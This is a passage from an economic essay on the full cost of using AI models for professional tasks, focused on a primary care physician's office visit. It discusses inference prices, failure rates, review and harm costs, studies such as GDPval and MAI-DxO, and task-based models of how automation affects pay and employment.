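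A reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and found that Ord's method overstated the hourly cost of AI work, a problem that better price data would not have fixed. Ord's dollar figure was the budget allowed for every task, but most successful runs cost far less. A model's measured horizon also keeps rising at high budgets largely because it succeeds at a few tasks much longer than the horizon, and Ord's method divided the cost of those long tasks by the shorter horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while an engineer would have cost $120 to $240.

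Across successive models, successful runs on tasks near the time horizon cost roughly 3 percent of what a person would have cost, with no upward trend. Time horizons also grew almost as fast under a strict budget, doubling about every three months when a run counted as a success only if it cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

The 3 percent is probably too low as an absolute figure, because the main analysis counted only successful runs, and models tend to succeed at cheaper tasks. Including failed runs raised the median for OpenAI's early reasoning models but changed it little for most other models. The costs are also estimates based on total token counts and list prices. Even if they were off by a factor of two or three, the models would still be far cheaper than engineers. The same sources of error apply to older and newer models, so those errors are unlikely to hide a steep upward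 trend.

The reply therefore seems right on its main point, that METR's data do not show AI becoming more expensive relative to human labour as tasks get longer. Ord's observation about diminishing returns holds up better, because getting the last bit of performance out of a given model costs far more per hour than giving it easier work. METR built on this in July 2026 by introducing an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a human given the same money. Its researchers have described a common pattern in which agents do better on small budgets and people on large ones.

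Diminishing returns also matter less as time passes after a model's release. In a related argument, Ord said the cost of heavy inference is a lasting burden because users pay it again with every use. Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last, because the dollar cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly.

### Paying for the failures

So far the example visit has assumed that the system succeeds. If it fails some of the time, the successful visits have to carry the cost of the failed ones:

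Cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If the frontier model handles 80 out of 100 visits properly, the clinic still pays for all 100, so each properly handled visit costs $0.32 / 0.8 = $0.40. The extra 8 cents is trivial next to $43, but the formula leaves out the cost of finding and fixing the 20 failures, which can be much larger.

Low success rates greatly raise the cost of a completed task because failed attempts also cost money. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, Anthropic reports scores of 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 and 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. If an attempt uses $10 of tokens on Fable 5.1, and the same number of tokens costs $8 on Fable 5.2, a completed project costs about $56 with the older model and $19 with the newer one. The lower token price reduces the cost of each attempt by a fifth, but the higher success rate alone would cut the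 cost per completed project by more than half.

Agents fail more often on longer tasks because there are more steps at which something can go wrong. In a separate 2025 analysis, Ord found that agents' success rates on METR's tasks fell roughly exponentially with task length. An agent that finishes half of all five-hour tasks would finish a quarter of ten-hour tasks and a sixteenth of twenty-hour tasks. Each attempt at a longer task also costs more, so the cost per success rises faster than the cost per attempt. The next table assumes this agent and a price per attempt of $10 for each hour the task would take a human, which is deliberately higher than METR's data suggest. It also assumes that the engineer costs $120 an hour and always succeeds.

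| Length of task in human hours | Success rate | AI cost per attempt | AI cost per success | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | $10 | $11 | $120 |
| 5 | 50% | $50 | $100 | $600 |
| 10 | 25% | $100 | $400 | $1,200 |
| 20 | 6% | $200 | $3,200 | $2,400 |
| 40 | 0.4% | $400 | $102,400 | $4,800 |

The agent is cheaper than the expert for tasks of up to about 18 hours but far from competitive at 40. A tenfold price cut would move the break-even point to about 34 hours, and doubling the agent's time horizon from five hours to ten would move it slightly further, to 36. By the reply's estimate, the horizon doubled about every three months, while the price of a given level of ability fell five- to tenfold in about a year. Gains in reliability have therefore probably done more than price cuts to make long tasks affordable.

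The table overstates the problem in one respect, because a team doesn't have to restart a forty-hour project after each failure. It can split the project into shorter pieces, check each one and keep the good parts. But the formula can also underestimate the cost of repeated attempts at the same task, because it assumes that failures are random and that somebody notices them. Software engineers can often detect failures by running a test. A model that misreads a patient's symptoms, however, may misread them the same way every time, so trying again may only produce another wrong answer.

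### How much buyers care about the price

Businesses and developers tend to use Claude more for the kinds of tasks that cost more, so price does not seem to decide which tasks they hand to AI. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sorted a million records from August 2025 into occupational tasks. The records came from businesses and developers that connect Claude to their own software and pay by the token. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks, yet they made up 44 percent of all use. Across occupational groups, a 1 percent higher cost went with about 3 percent more use.

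Expensive tasks may get more use because they are more valuable or because Claude does them well. When Appel and colleagues compared tasks that were similar in occupational category and in how people worked with the model, the relationship reversed, and a 1 percent higher cost went with 0.29 percent less use. This implies that customers respond to price, but weakly. Appel and colleagues call the result preliminary. It compares different tasks at a single moment, and their costs differ because some need more tokens, so it cannot show directly what would happen if Anthropic cut its prices.

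Taken at face value, the estimate means that a 10 percent price cut would raise use by about 3 percent and so reduce total spending by about 7 percent. Spending has instead grown rapidly, with Anthropic's revenue rising from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Lower prices can't explain that growth if customers respond to them so weakly, so most of it presumably came from more capable models and from firms learning to use them. Appel and colleagues suspect that access to information holds firms back more than cost does, because complex tasks need long inputs and the necessary facts are often scattered around a company or in employees' heads.

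Spending on AI now sometimes exceeds the pay of the people using it. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*, collects several cases. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said his team's compute costs far more than its employees. A software engineer in Stockholm said he probably spends more than his salary on Claude, and Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April. These cases cover one team, one person and one budget, and none shows a company whose whole AI bill exceeds its payroll. Catanzaro's team also does deep-learning research, which needs a great deal of computing in any case.

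Large token bills also don't mean that AI costs more than a person for the same task. Some heavy users have bills of more than $150,000 a month, often with several agents working at once. At 32 cents each, $150,000 would pay for about 470,000 of the example visits, which would take the family physician 117 years. The extra output may not be worth having, especially at companies such as Meta, which partly bases performance reviews on how much AI employees use.

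A clinic would have little reason to choose the cheaper model. The frontier model costs about 32 cents more per visit, so if it prevents one failure in every hundred visits, it saves money whenever a failure costs the clinic more than about $32.

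## What must be added to the AI's running cost before the comparison is fair?

For 32 cents, the clinic gets a frontier model's answer to a blood-pressure check, but nobody has read that answer yet. A physician may have to check it, correct it or see the patient herself after all. The advice may also lead to an injury, or to a blood test that the physician would not have ordered. The *full cost per accepted task* counts all of this for one result that the clinic can actually use:

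Full cost = inference + review + repair + integration + expected harm + follow-on spending

Review cost is the cost of an expert's time to check a result before anyone uses it. Repair is the cost of redoing the task when the reviewer rejects the result. Integration is the cost of connecting the software to patient records, keeping it secure and training the staff, divided by the number of tasks the software handles. Expected harm is the probability that an error gets past the reviewer, multiplied by the cost of such an error. Follow-on spending is the cost of the tests, drugs and referrals that result from the advice. Physicians also make mistakes and order tests, so for harm and follow-on spending only the difference between the AI and the physician counts.

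The table fills in these terms for the office visit, leaving out follow-on spending for now. The prices of the model and the physician's time are the ones used earlier, and the other inputs are invented.

| Term | Assumption | Cost per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Frontier model | $0.32 |
| Review | Physician spends 5 minutes at $2.17 a minute | $10.85 |
| Repair | Physician redoes 20 percent of visits at $43.42 | $8.68 |
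| Integration | $20,000 a year over 4,000 visits | $5.00 |
| Expected harm | One extra serious error per 1,000 visits, costing $5,000 | $5.00 |
| Total | | $29.85 |

The clinic still saves $13.57 compared with the physician's $43.42, but inference is only about 1 percent of the total. The saving disappears if the AI's advice leads to an extra $14 of tests per visit.

### How often the AI has to be right

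The physician's time is the largest cost in the table, so it matters how often she can accept the AI's answer. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI worked this out for a simple scenario in *GDPval* (2025). An expert gives the task to an AI model, reviews the result and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. If M is the inference cost, R the review cost, H the cost of the expert doing the task herself and w the share of results she accepts, then:

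Expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

The AI saves money if this is less than H, which simplifies to M + R < w × H. The expert pays for inference and review every time, and each accepted result saves her the whole cost of the task. The share she has to accept is therefore:

w > (M + R) ÷ H

Suppose a specialist's report takes $60 of her time, an AI draft costs 20 cents, and checking the draft takes a quarter as long as writing the report, which costs another $15. To break even, she has to accept at least $15.20 / $60, or 25.3 percent, of the drafts. If the price of a draft falls to 2 cents, she still has to accept 25.0 percent. Halving the checking time instead lowers the threshold to 12.8 percent. A software company that wants its product to save this specialist money should therefore make drafts quicker to check before it makes them cheaper.

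The remaining costs are added to M and R. If integration, harm and follow-on spending add $50 per report, the total is $65.20. That is more than the $60 the report costs without AI, so using the AI would lose money even if she accepted every draft.

Inference prices matter much more when nobody reviews the results. A hospital might have a model search every patient's record each night for dangerous drug combinations, a job it would never pay pharmacists to do by hand. For 100,000 records, a fall in price from 20 cents to 2 cents per record cuts the nightly bill from $20,000 to $2,000, which could decide whether the hospital runs the search. But without a reviewer, nobody rejects bad results, so the cost of repair falls to zero while the expected cost of harm goes up.

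Inference prices also matter for very long tasks. The agent in the last section succeeded on one in sixteen 20-hour tasks (6.25 percent) at $200 per attempt, while an engineer cost $2,400 per task. If the engineer spends an hour checking each attempt, at a cost of $120, the agent has to succeed 13.3 percent of the time to break even. At $20 per attempt, that threshold falls to 5.8 percent, and the agent barely pays off.

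### What GDPval found

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark for testing AI models on realistic professional work. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's product with the human expert's without knowing which was which.

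Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original 2025 test, matched or beat the expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons. For the cost analysis, the researchers had prices only for OpenAI's models. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, which cost $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing the AI's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. The table shows how many times cheaper the AI was than the expert, first on running cost alone and then when the expert reviews the result and redoes the task if necessary.

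| Model | Share of results that passed | Cheaper on running cost alone | Cheaper with review and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 times | 0.90 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 times | 1.13 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 times | 1.18 times |

GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model to run and the only one that lost money. GPT-5 cost about 11 times as much, roughly 76 cents per task, but it passed three times as often. Under the formula, a model had to pass about 24 percent of the time to break even. GPT-5 passed often enough, but its cost advantage over the expert shrank from 474 times to 1.18 times once the added costs were counted.

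Newer models pass far more often. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in 70.9 percent of comparisons in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 in 83 percent in March 2026. If the running and review costs had stayed the same as for GPT-5, the AI would be 1.9 times cheaper than the expert with the first model and 2.4 times cheaper with the second. Even a perfect model would be at most 4.2 times cheaper, because each review would still take $86 of the expert's time. Saving more would require making reviews faster or skipping them.

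The formula probably understates the savings in some ways. It assumes that the expert discards a rejected result and starts over, when in practice she could often fix it. When other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in 23 percent of ratings they preferred the AI's version. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the cost of checking human work, which many firms do anyway.

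Other omissions favour the AI. The tasks came with complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of the context, as a busy manager might. The analysis also doesn't account for expensive mistakes. In about 3 percent of their ratings of GPT-5's losing work, graders called it catastrophic, for example because it gave the wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of the time, which suggests that nearly 2 percent of all its results were catastrophic. If each one went unnoticed and cost $20,000, the expected harm would be about $366 per task, slightly more than the expert's fee. Human experts would make some catastrophic mistakes too, but the researchers did not measure how many.

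### The tests the AI orders

GDPval counts costs only until someone accepts the result. In medicine, much of the spending comes after that, because the result is often a plan for more care. A study by Goldhaber-Fiebert, Aran and colleagues in *NEJM AI* (October 2026) measured how much that care would cost. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) summarises the study.

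Researchers gave 24 AI systems public, anonymized notes from 200 real visits to US clinics and emergency departments. Each system read what the patient had come in with and wrote its own plan, which the researchers compared with the treating physician's recorded plan. Other AI models extracted the orders from both plans, and the researchers priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates.

According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), plans from 20 general-purpose AI systems cost an average of $314 per visit, while the physicians' plans cost $97. The systems' averages ranged from $209 to $599, and plans from systems built for medicine cost no less. Tests accounted for $176 of the AI total and $71 of the physicians', and extra referrals to specialists added about as much to the gap as the extra tests did. The AI systems also recommended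 nearly twice as many new medications.

Most of the extra testing came from visits where the physician had ordered no tests, which made up about two-thirds of all visits. Depending on the system, the AI added tests in 45 to 79 percent of those visits, usually standard blood work such as a blood count, cholesterol or thyroid function. When the researchers told the systems to be cost-conscious, or to be extremely unwilling to spend money, the cost fell but stayed above the physicians'.

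The $217 difference per visit is five times the $43 that Medicare pays for the physician's work in a routine office visit. Over 4,000 visits a year, the difference would total $868,000, while replacing the physician's part of every visit would save at most $174,000. The true difference for blood-pressure checks is probably smaller, because the study included emergency visits and anyone who reviewed the plans would remove some of the tests.

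It is harder to tell how much of the extra care was waste. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The study did not track patients' outcomes, so it cannot show whether the AI's plans would have made them healthier. The physicians had also examined the patients, while the AI had only the notes. A physician who has seen that a patient looks well can skip a test that a reader of the notes might reasonably want.

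A clinic might not notice the $217, since insurers and patients pay most of it. Under fee-for-service payment, in which providers earn more by doing more, the clinic might even profit from extra tests. Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center argue that, under this payment system, AI is more likely to raise total health spending than to slow it in the short to medium term, even as it improves access and quality. A clinic can therefore save money by using AI while total health spending rises.

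### When AI orders fewer tests

Evidence from a Microsoft system points the other way. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for every further fact. A separate model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. The researchers counted each round of questions as costing $300 and priced the tests from a large US health system's 2023 price list.

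Their own system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks the tests that would best tell them apart, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth looks for cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help, and the fifth checks for mistakes. The table adds the cost per correct diagnosis to the published results.

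| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist physicians | 20% | $2,963 | $14,800 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | $5,600 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO using o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 | $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO, set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |

The physicians were at a disadvantage because they worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A newer version of the study, published by Microsoft in *Science* in October 2026, let some physicians use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 percent of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36 percent for these physicians. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator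 Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system's estimated test costs were again lower. But the physicians were still generalists, and a hospital would normally send cases this hard to specialists.

The two sets of results seem to conflict mostly because they come from different situations. The *NEJM AI* study used ordinary visits, and in most of them the physician ordered no tests. On those visits, an AI system can only match the physician's spending on tests or exceed it. The journal cases are medical puzzles that call for long and costly investigations, so choosing tests well can save thousands of dollars. Each of them also has a diagnosis to find, unlike most clinic visits for a headache.

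The systems also had different instructions. Without the panel, o3 spent 2.6 times as much as the physicians, close to the 3.2 times in the *NEJM AI* study. MAI-DxO reduced spending by making cost control one of the panel's jobs. A model can also learn some of this restraint in training. *MedAction* (2026) describes a model trained for step-by-step diagnosis that scored 70 percent on 100 hard cases, with about $1,011 of tests per case. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 62 percent and spent about $1,162. The evidence suggests that current models order too many tests by default, and that developers can correct this by making cost part of the goal.

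How far they should correct it depends partly on values. Setting MAI-DxO for maximum accuracy costs $4,787 more per case and produces 5.6 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks that AI which always does the most for each patient would put the country on a path to bankruptcy. He also expects that making cost-effectiveness the default would quickly bring back talk of "death panels". Owens and Bettelheim (2026) report in *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* that he proposes having the software offer several plans and explain the trade-offs of each.

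### A precedent with nurse practitioners

Hospitals have experience replacing an expensive expert with a cheaper one. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training, can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, and they earn much less than physicians. In a 2022 working paper, *The Productivity of Professions*, the economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen compared the two professions in 44 emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where nurse practitioners could treat patients without physician supervision.

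Departments may give sicker patients to physicians, so a simple comparison of physicians and nurse practitioners would mislead. Chan and Chen instead used day-to-day changes in how many nurse practitioners were on duty. A patient who arrives when more of them are working is more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to how ill the patient is.

Patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed about 11 percent longer in the emergency department and were about 20 percent more likely to have a preventable hospital stay within 30 days. Nurse practitioners also ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often. On average, these extra costs exceeded the savings on pay. The hourly wage was therefore a poor guide to the cost of a patient's care, and a price per token could be a poor guide for the same reason.

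Nurse practitioners and physicians also overlap a great deal in productivity, despite the difference in their averages. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician 38 percent of the time. Hospitals could therefore save money by assigning cases to the right individuals, whatever their profession. AI systems also differ widely. The *NEJM AI* study found that the most expensive system recommended nearly three times as much care as the cheapest.

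### Accuracy with real users

The break-even formula requires the share of results that are usable in practice, which can be far lower than a benchmark score. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search.

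When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time, and their users did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group.

Both users and models contributed to the problem. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models also gave inconsistent answers. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned a correct condition, users often did not include it in their answer.

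In the $60 report example, a drop from 94.9 to 34.5 percent would cut the saving from about $42 per report to less than $6. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. But the drop did not come from a lack of medical knowledge, and the researchers found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted it. MAI-DxO's results also come from simulated patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that these results don't establish how real patients would fare, and Microsoft plans to study that with a Boston hospital.

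*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study in Nigeria, found a similar gap with trained staff. Health workers at two outpatient clinics wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an AI model. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were happy with the advice. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who examined the same patients on site saw little or no improvement. This is a reason to be careful with any study that judges medical advice from written notes, including the *NEJM AI* one.

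### Harm compared with what?

Expected harm is the hardest term to estimate, because serious errors are rare and patients' injuries take time to appear. The NOHARM benchmark is a partial substitute that measures how often an AI's advice could cause severe harm if someone followed it exactly. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 cases in which a primary care physician at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice, with details altered to protect patients. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or hurt the patient. The July 2026 version adds 1,000 variants of the cases with irrelevant details changed, and every model did worse on those.

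The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a test the patient needed. Clinical tools that search medical literature before answering had the best results. If one in a hundred of these potentially severe errors led to an injury costing $50,000, the expected harm would be about $15 per case with the safest system and $123 with the worst. That difference is far larger than any difference in token prices, though the clinic may not pay for the harm.

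These rates are probably higher than the real ones. The grading software often counted an action as missing if the AI had only implied it, and a physician who read the advice would fill in some of the gaps. The cases were also unusually puzzling, since the primary care physician had needed help with them.

In a randomised experiment, 101 generalist physicians wrote better plans for some of the cases when they could consult GPT-5.4 or other AI tools. But they often ignored good suggestions, and they still scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the physicians' own plans would have scored higher than either alone. Most errors were omissions, so pooling a physician's list with an AI's can fill gaps in both.

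In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors went further, arguing that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a physician correct it tends to make the result worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their main evidence, an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that teams of people and AI did worse than AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in medical AI, and the four writers concede that most of the evidence comes from simulations. If they are right, a clinic that has physicians review such tasks pays $10.85 a visit for worse care. The table at the start of this section assumes instead that review prevents harm. Which assumption is right will depend on the task and on how many errors reviewers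 catch.

Wu and colleagues also scored doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than any AI system they tested. The AI's expected harm should be compared with a physician's when the patient can see one this week. If the patient would otherwise wait months for a specialist, the fair comparison is closer to doing nothing, and the harm term in the formula could be negative even for a fairly poor AI system.

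## When does automating tasks replace the professional?

In the last section's invented example, an AI system does a blood-pressure check for $29.85, all costs included, and the physician's part of the same visit costs $43.42. A clinic that trusted those figures would use the AI for the checks. But the physician has other tasks, and we can't predict from this comparison whether she will end up with more patients, lower pay or no job.

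### What follows a cheaper task

Economists usually approach this with a task-based model of labour. In such a model, a firm makes its product by completing a set of tasks, and it gives each task to whichever worker or machine does it at the lowest cost per unit. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, write the condition for a machine to take over as:

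w ÷ (γ × f) > R ÷ φ

Here w is the worker's hourly wage, and γ × f is how much of the task she completes in an hour, which depends on how well her skills fit it. R is the machine's hourly cost, and φ is how much of the task it completes in an hour. For the physician, the left side is $130 an hour divided by three checks an hour, or about $43 a check.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed much of the theory of how automating tasks affects demand for workers, which Restrepo (2023) reviews in *Automation*. Suppose a practice's physicians work 1,000 hours a week, 300 of them on notes and forms, and AI takes over all 300. Economists call that loss the displacement effect. Each visit now costs the practice less, so it may see more patients. If the extra visits take 150 hours, this productivity effect offsets half the loss. New tasks, such as following up on warnings from the AI, might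 add another 50 hours, bringing the physicians' total to 900. If the extra visits took 350 hours instead, the total would be 1,100, and the practice would need more physicians than before.

The per-task comparison explains only the loss of the 300 hours. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) derive an exact cost condition for giving a task to an AI system, which spreads the system's training cost over its uses and includes an allowance for risk. They state that their model doesn't cover new tasks, wages or employment.

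The comparison also leaves out the rest of the job. *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay by economist Erik Brynjolfsson, notes that O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 26 tasks for radiologists besides reading mammograms, such as comforting a worried patient.

### The tasks that remain

Computers took over much of the routine work of bookkeepers and stock clerks after 1980, and the two jobs then changed in opposite ways. The figures below are from *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), with pay adjusted for inflation.

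| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain the contrast by the tasks that computers left to each group of clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept solving problems and making decisions, which takes specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept counting, weighing and shelving.

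Their model assumes that a worker must do all the tasks in her job that machines don't do, and that a more expert worker can do a less expert worker's tasks but not the other way round. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter an occupation. If a machine takes over that task, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, each expert produces and earns more, but no new people qualify. Employment then falls relative to occupations that have become easier to enter.

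To test this on 303 US occupations, Autor and Thompson scored the expertise in each task from the words that describe it, because specialists have their own vocabulary. This avoided judging each task by hand. A word counts as expert if it is rare in general reading material and appears mostly in one subject, as "luminance" does, and a task's score is the average for its words. Occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and about 36 percent more in 2018, which supports the measure.

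Autor and Thompson then compared a government catalogue of job tasks from 1977 with O\*NET's list for 2018. The wording of the same task differs between the two, so they used a language model to convert each description into numbers that represent its meaning, then matched descriptions whose numbers were close enough. A 1977 task with no match counts as removed, such as file clerks operating keypunch machines, and a 2018 task with no match counts as added.

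Across occupations, a 0.1 standard deviation rise in expertise went with about 1.8 percent higher pay and 5 percent lower employment when the number of tasks was held constant. Separately, a 10 percent increase in the number of tasks went with about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent higher employment.

These correlations could have many causes, so Autor and Thompson also looked at routine tasks, which computers took over everywhere. Routine tasks fell from 50 percent of all tasks in 1977 to 32 percent in 2018. Using only each occupation's 1977 tasks, they calculated how its average expertise would change if it lost all the routine ones. Pay later rose in occupations with a predicted gain in expertise and fell in those with a predicted loss.

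The evidence on employment is weaker. In the test based on routine tasks, the predicted change in expertise had almost no relationship with employment until Autor and Thompson excluded four occupations that had nearly collapsed (telephone operators and three groups of machine operators). They had already left out typists, mail carriers and bank tellers because every task listed for those jobs was routine, which left no remaining tasks to average. Their model assumes that some human work always remains in an occupation, so it is least reliable for occupations that machines take over almost entirely, which is the case professionals fear most.

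Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employers may instead have needed fewer accounting clerks because software made each one more productive. Falling demand would normally push pay down, but pay rose, which favours the expertise explanation. However, average pay also rises when the least skilled clerks leave, and the data are too imprecise to separate that from raises for those who stayed.

Changes in expertise also explain only about 4 percent of the variation in pay growth across occupations. Lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), also titled *Expertise*, use taxi drivers and chauffeurs to illustrate the role of other forces. Between 1980 and 2018 their number rose by 249 percent, while their pay grew by 16 percent, compared with 20 percent in other occupations. Navigation software made knowing the streets less important, but ride-hailing apps brought in many new passengers.

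### A physician without paperwork, and one without diagnosis

Suppose AI takes over a family physician's documentation: visit notes, billing codes and insurance forms. This work requires little expertise by medical standards. The same people are qualified to do the rest of her job, and each has more time for it. Autor and Thompson's model predicts higher pay for physicians and flat or falling employment relative to other occupations.

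If AI takes over diagnosis, the number of additional people who could do a physician's job depends on the hardest task that remains. Surgeons would still have to operate, so few new people could enter surgery. Family physicians would still examine patients, explain treatment and persuade them to take their medication, but nurse practitioners already do all of that. If the law allowed it, more people could do the family physician's job, and their competition would reduce the part of family physicians' pay that comes from scarcity.

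Autor and Thompson's estimates give a rough idea of the size of these effects. File clerks lost 13 percent of their 1977 tasks, and because those tasks were relatively inexpert, the average expertise of the job rose by 0.23 standard deviations. The table shows the estimated effects when an occupation's expertise rises by that amount because it loses inexpert tasks, or falls by that amount because it loses expert ones. It compares both cases with similar occupations whose tasks did not change.

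| | Effect of changed expertise | Effect of having fewer tasks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses inexpert tasks: pay | +3.4% | −2.9% | +0.4% |
| Loses inexpert tasks: employment | −15% | −17% | −29% |
| Loses expert tasks: pay | −3.3% | −2.9% | −6.2% |
| Loses expert tasks: employment | +18% | −17% | −2% |

An occupation that loses its easy tasks ends up with fewer people on about the same pay, while one that loses its hard tasks keeps about the same number of people on lower pay. Physicians who expect a raise once AI does their paperwork may therefore be disappointed, unless they use the time saved to see more patients. The estimates are uncertain, especially for how having fewer tasks affects pay, where the effect could be zero. They also describe four decades of computerisation, and the number of physicians would probably change more slowly than the number of clerks because it depends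 on licences and residency places.

Paperwork is also only part of what clinicians do besides treating patients. Ercole (2026), in *Healthcare AI for Automation or Allocation?*, had a language model sort the O\*NET tasks of health occupations by the main kind of coordination they involve. Weighted by how often clinicians do them, 35 percent of their tasks were monitoring, which includes documentation and audits, 31 percent were adapting to changes and handing over work, 27 percent were finding information, and 7 percent were reaching decisions with others. The last two made up larger shares than in other health jobs, and Ercole suggests that tools for them may help clinicians more than tools for documentation. The percentages count tasks, so they don't measure how many hours each kind takes.

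Averages for an occupation can also hide winners and losers within it. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) estimates workers' skills from their job histories in a long-running US survey, then simulates automation by language models. In the simulation, office workers who had chosen their jobs because they were good at processing records left those jobs and lost pay, while colleagues who were better with customers stayed and gained. The largest gains went to people who had avoided these jobs because of the record-processing and could now move into them. By the same logic, automating diagnosis would hurt a brilliant diagnostician with a poor bedside manner more than an average one whose patients trust her.

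AI can also open a job to less skilled people by making its tasks easier, without taking over any of them. Althoff and Reichardt call this simplification. In their simulation of moderate AI progress, it is the main reason the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 percent. Average wages rise by 28 percent, mostly because of automation and higher productivity, but by only 0.3 percent when the simulation includes the cost of learning to use AI, which is highest for less skilled workers. The results depend on language models' ratings of how AI will affect each task, so their direction is more believable than their size.

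### When one bad step spoils the result

So far we have valued each task separately, but in many professional services a mistake in one step ruins the others. A perfectly performed operation on the wrong knee leaves the patient worse off. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model of this idea, called the O-ring model after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the model multiplies the quality of the steps together, so small differences in reliability lead to large differences in output.

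*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to machines. In this version, a worker has a fixed amount of time, and when a machine takes over one task, she spends the time saved on the others and does them better.

In an example with invented numbers, a medical visit has four steps: taking the history, examining the patient, making the diagnosis and agreeing on a plan. The visit is worth $100 if all four go right and nothing otherwise. The physician has 20 minutes. She gets a step right 90 percent of the time if she spends 5 minutes on it, 93 percent with almost 7 minutes, 96 percent with 10 and 98 percent with 20. The AI gets each of its steps right 95 percent of the time, and its running cost is small enough to ignore.

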